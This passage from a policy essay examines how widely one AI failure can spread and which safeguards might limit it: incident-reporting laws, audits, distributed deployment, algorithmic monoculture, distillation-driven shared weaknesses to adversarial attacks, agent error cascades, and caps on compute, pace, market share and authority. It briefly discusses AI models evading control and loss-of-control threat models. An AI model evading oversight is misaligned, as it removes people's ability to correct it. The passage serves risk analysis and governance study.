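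Illinois is the only one of the three to require independent audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that auditors will check each year whether large developers comply with the law and have adequate internal controls for doing so. At the federal level, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that they must hire them by 31 December, a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due.

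| Measure | Starts | Could it stop a failure in progress? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports within 15 days (California) | January 2026 | Only a very slow one |
| Reports within 72 hours (New York) | January 2027 | Only one that lasts for days |
| Reports within 24 hours of finding imminent danger | With each state's law | Sometimes, if the authority that receives the report can act |
| Annual audits (Illinois) | January 2028 | No, but they could find weak controls beforehand |
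| Outside auditors (White House accord) | By 31 December 2026 | No, but they could find weak controls beforehand |

In the billion-user example, the fault reaches everyone within six hours, long before a 72-hour report is due. Reports could still help with a slower failure, such as a flaw that one hospital discovers months before the others would.

The definitions exclude most of the accidents that worry advocates of limits. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420. Definitions* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Developers must also report some other incidents, such as a "loss of control" that injures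 someone, but the law does not define "loss of control." California's definitions are nearly the same. If a dropped minus sign killed 60 patients, the developer would probably not have to report it under either law, and it would not have to report an ordinary outage.

None of these measures requires a developer to stop a faulty model. A California State Assembly analysis of a draft of SB 53 noted that developers would have to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but would not have to keep that ability. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model for 45 days after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary by a supporter of the bill. A suspension might stop a failure that unfolds over days, but not one that takes minutes, and it could itself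 do great harm if hospitals depended on the model.

Reports and audits are more useful for preventing the next failure. Bishop credited aviation's good record to repairs made after faults appear, and reports make such repairs more likely. The same commentary notes that aviation usually protects people from punishment if they promptly report a near miss, and that its crash investigators can demand evidence. The FRONTIER Act would not give the office receiving AI reports the power to demand evidence.

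California and New York also exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Officials may share the reports with other government bodies, but the required summaries are annual and anonymised, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. A hospital could therefore wait a year to read about a fault in the model it uses, and still be unable to tell that the summary refers to that model.

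## Spreading AI over many separate or smaller systems

Distributed deployment is the last of the safeguards in premise 4. It is meant to limit in advance how many people a fault can reach, so that even one that goes unnoticed for days affects only a few. Three proposals go by this name, and each divides something different.

### Three forms of distribution

Several companies can share the market for large models. If five providers each served a fifth of a country's hospitals, an update like the one that dropped minus signs would reach only a fifth of them. But each provider's model would do as many jobs and hold as many permissions as before, so a hospital that used one model for everything could still lose everything at once.

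Small, specialised models can replace a general one. A hospital group might use one model to read laboratory results, another to check prescriptions and another to plan shifts. If the laboratory model fails, the group can still plan its shifts. But splitting up the work does not necessarily reduce the number of customers who depend on each model. If every hospital in the country buys the same laboratory model, a fault in it still affects all their laboratories.

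A developer can also release a model openly, so that anyone can download its parameters and run a copy. An outage then affects one holder at a time. The order that switched off Fable 5 could not have switched off a model already running on thousands of private machines. But a flaw in the released model is present in every copy, and each holder has to install the correction, as with PHP.

| | An outage reaches | A flaw in the model reaches | A correction reaches |
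|---|---|---|---|
| One large provider | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| Five equal providers | A fifth of customers | A fifth, if the models differ | The same fifth |
| One specialised model per task | One task | One task, for all who use that model | The same users |
| An openly released model | One holder | Every holder | Holders who install it |

Only specialised models reduce what a single model can do. The other two forms divide use or control and leave capability alone.

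### The case for smaller parts

Perrow wanted engineers to build software from modules, separate components with few connections between them. Engineers can test or replace one module without disturbing the rest, and a fault in one has few ways to spread. He thought Windows was more vulnerable because Microsoft had integrated so many functions into it.

Some people want to build AI from separate components. A developer would start with a base model of modest ability, and software would attach a specialised component for each task, such as reading scans, then remove it afterwards. A nuclear fuel factory similarly brings together only the enriched uranium it needs for the next fuel rod, so that there is never enough in one place to start a chain reaction. Developers could test each component separately, with stricter standards for the dangerous ones, and add a delay or a check wherever two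 components connect.

Testing the components separately would miss faults that arise only when they work together, as happened on the Mars Polar Lander. The components also share a base model and the program that chooses among them, so a fault in either could affect every task. The design therefore does more to limit what the system can do at any moment than to reduce how much can fail at once.

prue (2025), in *AI in Government*, recommends that governments use both kinds of model: large ones for open-ended problems and smaller ones, which may be easier to audit, for particular functions. The requirements for diversity would be strictest in areas such as national security and the courts. This has a cost. The forum post *resilience via fragmented power* points out that disconnected systems are less convenient and often less efficient, so people have to choose them deliberately.

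### Whether a shared algorithm makes decisions worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing a more accurate algorithm can be worse than using separate, less accurate ones, even in ordinary times. Critics of monoculture often compare it to planting a single crop, which does well until a disease destroys the whole harvest, but that comparison suggests that sharing the algorithm is worse only in a crisis.

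In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available. A firm can use its own evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

Suppose there are three applicants, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Each pair of applicants in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for the evaluators and by 0.46 for the algorithm. The evaluators then put the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is:

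| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its own evaluator** | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each gets 6.18, compared with 6.21 if both had kept their evaluators. The firm that chooses second has to take the next name on a list that may be wrong, whereas its own evaluator would have reassessed the remaining applicants.

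The loss in this example is only about half a percent, and it disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two plausible conditions, there is always some algorithm more accurate than the evaluators that both firms would choose even though it leaves both worse off.

Raghavan later defended monoculture against many of its critics in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which rejects the common objection that a shared algorithm excludes more people. Kim and colleagues found such exclusion in a simulation that counted interviews, but Hedden and Raghavan count jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people go without a job whichever algorithms the firms use. Even when firms share an algorithm, the runner-up at one firm may be the best applicant left for the next, so someone rejected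 by one firm may still be hired by another.

Critics also fear that a shared algorithm could shut out a whole social group, since one algorithm is more likely to be biased against that group than 90 separate algorithms all are. Hedden and Raghavan reply that separate algorithms can shut out people whom none of them ranks low. If each firm hires only its favourite applicant, and each has a different favourite, an applicant whom every firm ranks second gets no job. They grant that a shared algorithm is riskier if every available algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, but say that using one algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and remove.

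They find objections about information more convincing, because firms that judge applicants separately know more between them than any one algorithm does. In their simulations with 1,000 applicants, firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate estimate. But firms that shared the average of all the separate estimates did best, because every decision then used everything the firms knew.

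A shared algorithm can also lead the users who follow it to abandon a good option too early. If the option does badly at first by chance, they may never try it again. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups that learn only from their own results are less likely to miss the better of two options. But in a simulation of repeated hiring, pooling the groups' initial information identified the best workers about as well as keeping it separate, and it produced better hires along the way.

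Hedden and Raghavan admit that such a combined system may be impractical, because someone would have to collect every hiring manager's opinion, which might defeat the purpose of using an algorithm. They also cite a proof that if firms can choose between shared and independent rankings, the total value of their hires is at least half the best possible. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no serious risk to overall welfare in such a hiring market.

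### From hiring to disasters

The argument about exclusion depends on a fixed number of jobs, so that one applicant's loss is another's gain. That trade-off does not exist with blood tests, because misreading one patient's result does not give another patient a better reading. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work. They mention the danger of losing a whole harvest, but their models include no event in which everything fails at once.

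Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem does not fill this gap, because it also concerns the average quality of decisions, which can stay high even in a disaster. If every laboratory in a region stops for one day a year, the region still gets 99.7% of its usual results, but patients who needed treatment that day may die.

A service that averaged the readings of ten models might make fewer errors than a typical one of them, but every hospital using the service would depend on the program that does the averaging. If that program stopped or dropped minus signs, the hospitals would get no readings or wrong ones, however good the ten models were.

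Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to encourage variety, because a firm that finds good applicants others overlooked keeps the benefit. A hospital has less reason to pay for an unusual model. It may be no better than the common model when both are working, and when the common model fails, much of the benefit of having a different one goes to patients whom other hospitals can't treat.

### Whether the parts are separate

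Dividing AI among more companies helps less if the companies depend on the same things. prue notes that most advanced AI runs on Nvidia's chips, so a fault in the chips' software could disable models from several developers. The US Department of Defense faced a similar problem from the 1960s to the 1980s, and required that at least two plants be able to make each critical military component. A rule like this would not make the models more varied, and Ross and colleagues found that models react more alike as they become more capable.

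Separate parts can also be built with the same tools. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a series of failures at Amazon's online store in March 2026, after the company had required most of its engineers to use its coding agent, Kiro. Internal documents linked the failures to AI-assisted changes, though Amazon disputed that its AI tools were to blame. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that if AI models with similar blind spots write, defend and test a program, they may all miss some of the same defects.

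Developers often train small models to imitate the answers of larger ones, a method called distillation. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, investigated whether distillation gives different models the same weaknesses. They estimated how many different attacks it would take to defeat the safeguards of every model in a group, where a low number means that the models share weaknesses.

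| Average number of attacks needed | Before distillation | After training on DeepSeek-R1's answers | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Six models, five of them from the Qwen family | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

Part of the decline could be because each model had become easier to attack. But in a third group, of ten small models, the number of attacks needed to defeat 85% of the group fell by 15%, while the models' individual resistance fell by only about 5%. This is good evidence that models can come to share more weaknesses without becoming much weaker individually. But it concerns deliberate attacks, and does not show that the models also came to make more of the same ordinary mistakes.

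Developers can make some shared mistakes rarer. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how to train several accurate models on one dataset so that they seldom all fail on the same case. Repeating the training with new random choices can help if a mistake comes from random choices during training, but not if the data contain no relevant cases. Suppose that one patient in 1,000 has a certain blood disorder and the models learn from 1,000 patients' records. There is a 37% chance that none of those patients has the disorder, in which case all the models may miss it, however many there are. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to 0.7%.

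Sharing a model also raises estimates of how much money a firm should hold against its agents' mistakes. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, a single agent requires $2,245 to cover losses with 99% confidence. With 256 independent agents, the figure falls to $153 each, because unusually large and small losses largely cancel out. If the agents share a base model, the figure is about five times as high, roughly $765 each. Using many agents still helps, but sharing a model removes almost 30% of the saving. These are modelled figures, and they cover only losses that money can compensate for.

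Agents that exchange messages can also spread one another's errors. In an experiment in *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted a small error in the instructions of the first agent in a team and counted how many others adopted it. When the agents worked in a chain, the error passed from one to the next. When several agents reported to the same agent, their repetition reinforced the error, even though they had all received it from one source, so a hospital that adds more agents may not be adding independent checks.

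Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this tendency to reinforce errors "conformity bias". Designers may be able to estimate the danger beforehand. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measures how individual agents respond to faulty input and uses the results to predict how strongly different arrangements of agents spread errors. These predictions only compare arrangements, so they could help a hospital choose between two designs but would not show that either is safe enough.

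### Harm that does not depend on size

Even perfect separation helps only if a small unit can do only a small amount of harm. Suppose that 1,000 holders each run their own model, and that each has a 0.1% chance per year of a serious failure, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them has such a failure in a given year is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If each failure harms only that holder's customers, the harm is spread across many small failures. If any one holder can cause the full harm (the case where *a* is 0 in the splitting model), distribution raises the yearly chance of disaster to 63%, compared with 0.1% for one equally reliable provider. To bring it back to 0.1%, each holder would have to fail about a thousand times less often.

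In an early example from November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next over the internet. He had not meant it to do damage, but he misjudged how often it would copy itself, and it overwhelmed thousands of machines, perhaps a tenth of all those then connected. The harm depended on how the program spread, so it could be widespread even though Morris had no large user base. An AI agent at a small firm could make a similar mistake while trying to repair the firm's network.

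Bianchi and colleagues want to add availability to Perrow's two axes because few people can obtain what they need to build a nuclear reactor, but many can download an AI model and run it on ordinary hardware. A failure can then begin anywhere in the world, and many more groups have to handle the technology well. They overstate the effect when they say that availability "exponentiates" the risk. If holders fail independently, the chance of at least one failure grows at most in proportion to their number. For example, if each holder has a 0.1% chance of failure a year, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% a year for ten holders and 9.5% for a hundred.

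The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. He argues that if people could have made nuclear bombs from glass, metal and an electric current, so many could have built one that somebody would have used it.

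That example requires someone who wants to cause destruction, but Bostrom also considers technologies that would cause it by accident. The hypothesis does not show that the urn contains a black ball, and nobody knows whether AI is one. If it is, spreading it would be the worst possible response. Bostrom's remedies include much stronger policing and global governance, which would concentrate authority instead.

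Spreading AI over many systems suits failures like the faulty updates and outages described earlier, which mainly affected a provider's customers and the people they served. It does not suit a model that can start something that spreads on its own, or one whose single copy controls a whole region's circuit breakers.

### Who should be in charge

Spreading AI also spreads the authority to deal with its failures. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes between agents that belong to one organisation, agents from several organisations with common rules, and agents that meet on the open internet, where no one has authority over all of them. In each successive case, an organisation can do less by itself to stop a failure. A hundred small systems that exchange messages may therefore be harder to stop than one large system.

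Perrow thought that systems with complex interactions need local authority, because only people close to the trouble can work out what is happening, and they need the freedom to try things. Tightly coupled systems need central authority, because there is no time for debate and everyone has to carry out a prepared response at once. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs both kinds of authority, and Perrow doubted that any organisation could provide them together. This was one of his reasons for wanting to abandon nuclear power.

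AI companies and their customers face the same dilemma. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a program that the health-records company Epic sold to predict sepsis. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Hospital staff are well placed to notice that a program predicts what they already know. But if a faulty update reaches every hospital within an hour, the provider is better placed to withdraw it, because thousands of separate investigations will take too long.

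Researchers who study high-reliability organizations reply that authority can shift with the situation. On an aircraft carrier, officers direct routine operations, but even a junior member of the deck crew who sees danger can stop a landing. Similarly, a hospital could be allowed to switch off a model in its own wards without asking anyone, while the provider could still correct the model for all its customers.

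This works only if a local shutdown mainly affects the site where it is ordered. If one power company suddenly disconnects its plants, it may overload its neighbours' lines. Reserve capacity or a delay before orders take effect can loosen the coupling between systems first. Local staff then have time to understand the problem, which removes much of the need for central command.

### The case for resilience

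Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They want governments to aim for resilience, meaning the capacity to deal with harm when it comes. Many of their measures would be useful however AI develops: a stronger free press, more expertise in government, research on risks, early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They also favour competition between AI companies, open releases, and several regulators instead of one.

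They oppose nonproliferation, by which they mean keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open models. They think governments could not enforce it for long, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and costs keep falling. Nonproliferation would also make many applications depend on the same few models, which they compare to the 2000s, when worms spread easily because so many computers ran Windows. In their view, control should usually rest with the people who deploy and use AI, not with governments or model developers.

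This is a strong objection to some limits but not to all. A licence that only three companies could obtain would increase how much fails at once when one system fails. A rule that no model may serve more than a quarter of a region's hospitals would reduce the number of hospitals a single failure could affect, and would fit well with Narayanan and Kapoor's support for competition.

They admit that open releases might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend caution and readiness to change course. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Unlike a government, which can reverse a competition policy, a developer that regrets an open release can only publish a better model and hope that people switch. Developers could reduce this risk by first offering a model as a service, which they can withdraw, and releasing it openly only after it has been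 widely used for some time.

Resilience also requires that people survive the first failure well enough to learn from it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this likely because organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and only after it has worked well on less important tasks. They note that in August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown greatly since then, but the number of users is a poor measure of how much a hospital depends on a model.

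They also decline to weigh policies by the probability of catastrophe, because they think nobody has a sound basis for estimating it. The same uncertainty makes it hard to know which models are safe to release. Having a thousand independent holders of a model adds resilience if a single copy can do only limited harm, but if a copy can do unlimited harm, a disaster could start with any one of them. Someone has to judge which is the case before the model is released.

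## What a limit could restrict and what it would cost

Advocates of limits want to address the failures that backups, monitoring and separate systems don't cover, but they propose very different rules. A cap on market share would not stop one agent from opening every circuit breaker in a region, and a cap on training would not stop a faulty update from reaching every hospital within an hour.

### Five kinds of limit

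A government could cap a model's capability, either by testing the model or by restricting the computation used to train it. A weaker model could still serve every hospital in the country with the same permissions.

A limit could cap the share of a vital function that one model performs. For example, if no model could analyse more than a quarter of a region's blood tests, the region would need at least four models, though all four might run in the same data centre.

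A limit could restrict a single AI system's authority and connections. A power company's model might recommend opening a circuit breaker but be unable to open it, or it might control one district's grid but have no connection to the next district's.

A limit could slow growth by regulating how soon a company may use a stronger model, how fast an update may spread, or how quickly hospitals may come to depend on the model. Such a rule would not reduce existing concentration, so a provider with 90% of the market when the rule begins could keep that share.

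A limit could also leave size legal but make it more expensive, through charges or duties that rise with size. The charge has to rise faster than size to have much effect. A flat fee per customer would give a large provider no reason to split up, because its two halves would together pay the same as the whole. If harm grows as the square of size, a provider four times as large as another should pay 16 times as much in total, or four times as much per customer.

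| Limit on | Reduces | Leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Training scale or capability | Capability | Share of use, authority, shared foundations |
| Share of a vital function | Share of use | Capability, authority, and shared foundations unless the rule counts them |
| Authority and connections | Authority | Capability, share of use, shared foundations |
| Pace of growth | Future growth in whatever the rule covers | Existing concentration |
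| Charges or duties that rise with size | Whatever raises the charge, if splitting up is cheaper than paying | Whatever the charge ignores |

### How other industries limit size

Electricity grids come closest to directly limiting how much can fail at once. Britain's rules set a hard cap of 1,800 megawatts on the supply that one fault may remove, though regulators raised it from 1,320 megawatts in 2014 to make room for larger nuclear reactors. Continental Europe requires its grid operators to together hold enough fast reserve to survive the sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, roughly two of the largest reactors. That rule makes larger units more expensive because they require more reserve.

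On 9 August 2019, Britain's electricity grid operator was holding about 1,000 megawatts of reserve, enough to cover the loss of the largest single source then running. After a lightning strike, an offshore wind farm, a gas plant and many small generators disconnected within minutes, removing almost 1,900 megawatts. The reserve was too small to cover these failures, which had a common cause, and about 1.1 million customers lost power, most of them for less than an hour.

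European law on dangerous chemicals imposes duties on sites that reach certain storage thresholds, but it does not cap the amount they may store. A site with 10 tonnes of chlorine must notify the authorities and have a policy for preventing major accidents. At 25 tonnes it must also produce a detailed safety report and emergency plans. Companies cannot avoid these duties by storing smaller amounts of several toxic chemicals, because regulators divide the amount of each chemical by its threshold and add the results. A site with 15 tonnes of chlorine (threshold 25) and 100 tonnes of ammonia (threshold 200) has a total of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the stricter duties apply because the total is at least 1.

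Duties of this kind can lead companies to remove a hazard. In 2006 the Center for American Progress, a think tank, surveyed American sites that had to file plans for chemical accidents and found 284 that had switched to safer chemicals or processes, or had moved. Regulation was one of several reasons the companies gave, so the survey does not show how many would have made these changes without it.

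International rules for oil tankers long capped the size of each tank but not the size of the ship. A centre tank could hold at most 50,000 cubic metres, about a sixth of a supertanker's cargo. The cap limited how much oil could spill from one hole, but when the Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, the reef tore open eight of its eleven cargo tanks and about a fifth of its oil escaped.

For tankers delivered since 2010, regulators limit the average spill a design would produce across many possible collisions and groundings. A ship carrying 200,000 cubic metres is allowed to lose an average of 1.5% of its capacity, and one carrying 400,000 is allowed to lose 1.2%. Doubling the size of the ship therefore raises the permitted average spill by only 60%, from 3,000 to 4,800 cubic metres. Large spills from tankers fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about two a year in the 2010s, according to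 the tanker owners' pollution federation. Smaller tanks, double hulls and better navigation all contributed, but nobody can say how much of the decline came from the smaller tanks.

The world's most important banks must hold extra capital of 1% to 3.5% of their assets, weighted by risk. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a 2.5% surcharge needs an extra $25 billion of its owners' money. Size makes up only a fifth of the score that determines the surcharge. The rest reflects the bank's links to other institutions, how hard it would be to replace, its complexity and its business abroad.

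The surcharge makes size more expensive but has not stopped banks from growing. JPMorgan Chase, which has paid the highest rate, grew from about $2.3 trillion in assets in 2011 to $4 trillion in 2024, slightly more slowly than the American economy grew in dollars. Economists at the European Central Bank found that some banks reduced their score at the end of the year, when regulators measured it, by cutting back the activities that count towards it, and then expanded them again.

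American law also forbids a bank to buy another if the two would together hold more than 10% of the country's deposits. The cap does not apply to growth from winning customers or to the purchase of a failing bank. The second exception allowed JPMorgan, which already held more than 10%, to buy First Republic in 2023. Regulators wanted a buyer large enough to absorb First Republic, and AI regulators would feel the same pressure if a large provider failed.

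### What people have proposed for AI

In *Close the Gates* (2024), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argued for a hard, indefinite limit on how much computation goes into training a neural network and on how fast the network may run. In *How to not build AGI*, from Keep the Future Human, he later proposed caps of 10²⁷ operations in total and 10²⁰ per second, with companies reporting any model above 10²⁵ operations or 10¹⁸ per second. The cap on the total is about 50 times the estimated training computation of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

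The speed limit is looser than it sounds. Aguirre roughly estimates that GPT-4 needed about 560 trillion operations to produce each token (a word or part of one), and that seven tokens a second match the speed of human thought. A system at the limit could run such a model at about 180,000 tokens a second, roughly the combined pace of 25,000 people. The limit would not prevent a second system from running the same model at the same time.

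Aguirre proposes these caps because he fears that people would lose control of an AI much more intelligent than themselves. He also wants developers to be strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous. Systems that lack one of these properties could qualify for lighter rules. A model that only reads blood tests might therefore escape strict liability, even though one error in it could harm patients in every hospital that uses it.

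The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations works like the chemical thresholds. A company whose model crosses it must assess and reduce risks, but may still train a model a thousand times larger. The law's definition of systemic risk refers to effects across the whole market and their spread to other products, so the law is partly meant to address the scale of failure. But Hacker and colleagues object that the definition covers only risks specific to the most advanced models, although less advanced models can also discriminate or invent facts on a large scale.

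Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argued that capabilities were advancing too fast for risk prevention to keep up. The risks it named were loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for a law. The most novel would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

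Anthropic has set itself a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

Forecasters expect these waits to cause only short delays. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays would be short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. The two estimates are not independent, since both use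 models from Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project.

A 60-day wait before a new model could write code or training data for its successor would hardly reduce the scale of a failure, because the company could still sell the model to a billion people on the first day. The wait might help by giving people time to find a hidden flaw before the model could pass it on.

Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project prefer stronger limits on pace. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest allowing companies to use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Another option they give is to reserve perhaps 70% of each company's computing for customers and 25% for safety research that it must publish. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's computing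 would postpone an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine a compute cap with a deployment lag, because the cap slows progress immediately and the lag has more effect later.

These rules could increase another kind of concentration, the share of users who rely on one company. In one of Larsen and Dean's illustrations, the share of computing that serves customers rises from 19% to 51% as research shrinks. A company with that much more capacity to sell would probably cut its prices and win more users, so a faulty update would reach more people.

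Lifland and colleagues also propose capping risk itself, for example by requiring each company to keep its chance of causing an existential catastrophe below 1% per month. A company just under that limit would run a risk of about 11% a year. Five such companies would together run a risk of about 45% a year if their risks were independent. A limit on each company therefore does not limit the total risk, and this example would permit far more danger than most people would accept.

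The proposal most closely related to the scale of failure is to make it illegal for one company, or its algorithm, to dominate hiring or lending. Hedden and Raghavan quote it from a 2022 article by a philosopher and a law professor, who argued that one employer does an applicant no wrong by using a poor algorithm, but that the same mistake repeated by most employers can shut someone out of work altogether. As in premise 2, their concern is how many decisions one error affects, although the harm they had in mind is exclusion rather than disaster.

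The pair also saw the weakness of their remedy. Competing companies often train on the same few datasets, so their algorithms may reject the same people even if no company dominates the market. Researchers had trained many medical algorithms, for example, on patients from just three American states. The pair therefore looked for ways to make decisions differ. Several algorithms can be equally accurate overall yet reject different people, so employers could choose among them at random and lose little.

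### Whether computation is the right measure

Aguirre concedes that computation is a stand-in for capability, which is a stand-in for risk. Computation also becomes a less accurate measure of capability over time. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability each year, a model that needs 10²⁷ operations today will need about 10²⁶ in a little over three years. A fixed cap would permit much more capable models by then, so regulators would have to keep lowering it. As chips improved, regulators would also have to supervise smaller and smaller groups of chips.

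Computation has the advantage that inspectors can count it before anyone has built the model. Very large amounts of it require scarce, expensive chips from a handful of companies. Lifland and colleagues would measure capability more directly, with a combined score from many tests, some of them secret so that companies could not train for them. But a company has to build a model before anyone can test it, and by then the company has strong reasons to use it.

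To address the scale of failure, regulators would do better to score a model's use and authority than to rely on either measure, because they can count use and authority without knowing how the model was trained. The bank surcharge shows that such a score is feasible, but banks' year-end adjustments show that companies will try to game it.

### Reliability and lost benefits

A cap can make failures more frequent, because weaker models and smaller providers tend to make more mistakes. In the splitting model, small units lost their advantage once they failed about 2.7 times as often as the large one. This objection is strong against caps on capability, because they may add errors without reducing how many people each error reaches. It is weaker against caps on share, which let every provider use the best model it can build, and weaker still against limits on authority.

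A limit could sacrifice large benefits. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. A cap on capability might have prevented OpenAI from building that model. Aguirre argued in 2024 that AI below his limit could provide nearly all the benefits people really want from it. The mathematics results make that harder to believe, though he could reply that few people's lives depend on those problems.

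OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. The same kind of mistake could kill a patient in a hospital, but it did mathematicians little harm because they can check a proof before relying on it. A limit on capability would stop such work along with the dangerous uses, while a limit on authority would not affect it.

Software repair shows that slowing down can also have benefits. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, helped by a training delay that freed staff for the work. According to the technology writer Michael Parekh (2026), Anthropic's models found a large share of these issues, and its 14-day wait does not apply to safety and security work. The repairs therefore needed both capable models and people with time to use them.

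Delay would also lead to more deaths if AI leads to better medicine, as Amodei expects. Suppose a new treatment would save 10,000 people a year. Delaying it by 126 days would then lead to about 3,450 deaths. To save more lives than that by preventing a disaster that would kill ten million people, the delay would have to lower the chance of the disaster by at least 0.035 percentage points. Nobody can measure so small a change. The required reduction will seem small to people who think the risk of disaster is several per cent, but not to those who think it negligible.

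### Rivals who do not comply

Amodei opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Lifland answers that making very capable AI safe will probably take many years, far longer than that lead, so the United States needs an agreement with China in any case. Lifland and colleagues add that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have weaker models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal.

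Aguirre thinks China and the United States would each have to decide, out of self-interest, not to build superintelligence. They could then check on each other through the few companies that make advanced chips. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to attempt some form of pacing but complains that nobody has settled what it means. Until someone does, it is hard to say what a rival would have to do to comply.

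This objection is serious when the fear is an uncontrollable AI, because one country's restraint does not protect it from another's mistake. It matters much less when the concern is the scale of a failure. Britain's limit on the largest loss protects its grid whatever other countries do, and a cap on how many British hospitals use one model would similarly protect British patients. Britain would face higher costs, as it does with spare power stations, but it would not need other countries' agreement.

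### The power to enforce a limit

Aguirre wants the chips themselves to enforce the rules. Each could carry a list of other chips it may connect to, or run only as long as a regulator keeps renewing its permission. He says this would not require intrusive surveillance, because the rules would cover only a few large companies and the chips would report how much they compute without revealing the data or the model.

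Critics reply that Aguirre's comparison of AI chips to uranium fails. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can monitor the fuel without monitoring everyone who uses the electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, and no known device can block only the dangerous ones while keeping the rest private. Whoever ran a strict worldwide scheme would hold great power, and a government hostile to democracy could use the scheme to make that power permanent. The danger grows with the scope of the scheme. Requiring hospitals to use several models gives a regulator much less power to abuse than being able to switch off every large data centre.

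Such a switch could also become the largest single point of failure. If every chip needed fresh permission each hour, a fault in the licensing system would stop every AI service it covered within an hour, including services that shared no model, company or building. Anthropic's customers lost access to two models in June 2026 because of one government order. A regulator could reduce the danger by issuing permissions that last for months, but withholding renewal would then take months to stop a model.

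Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to keeping AI in few hands also applies to strict licences, which would leave customers with fewer models to choose from.

### Many copies of one model

A company could obey a cap on the size of its AI systems without reducing the number of people a single error could affect. Suppose no system may serve more than a million people. A company with a billion users could run a thousand systems of that size, all with the same model and the same updates. Each system would be legal, but an error in one update, such as a dropped minus sign, would still reach all billion users.

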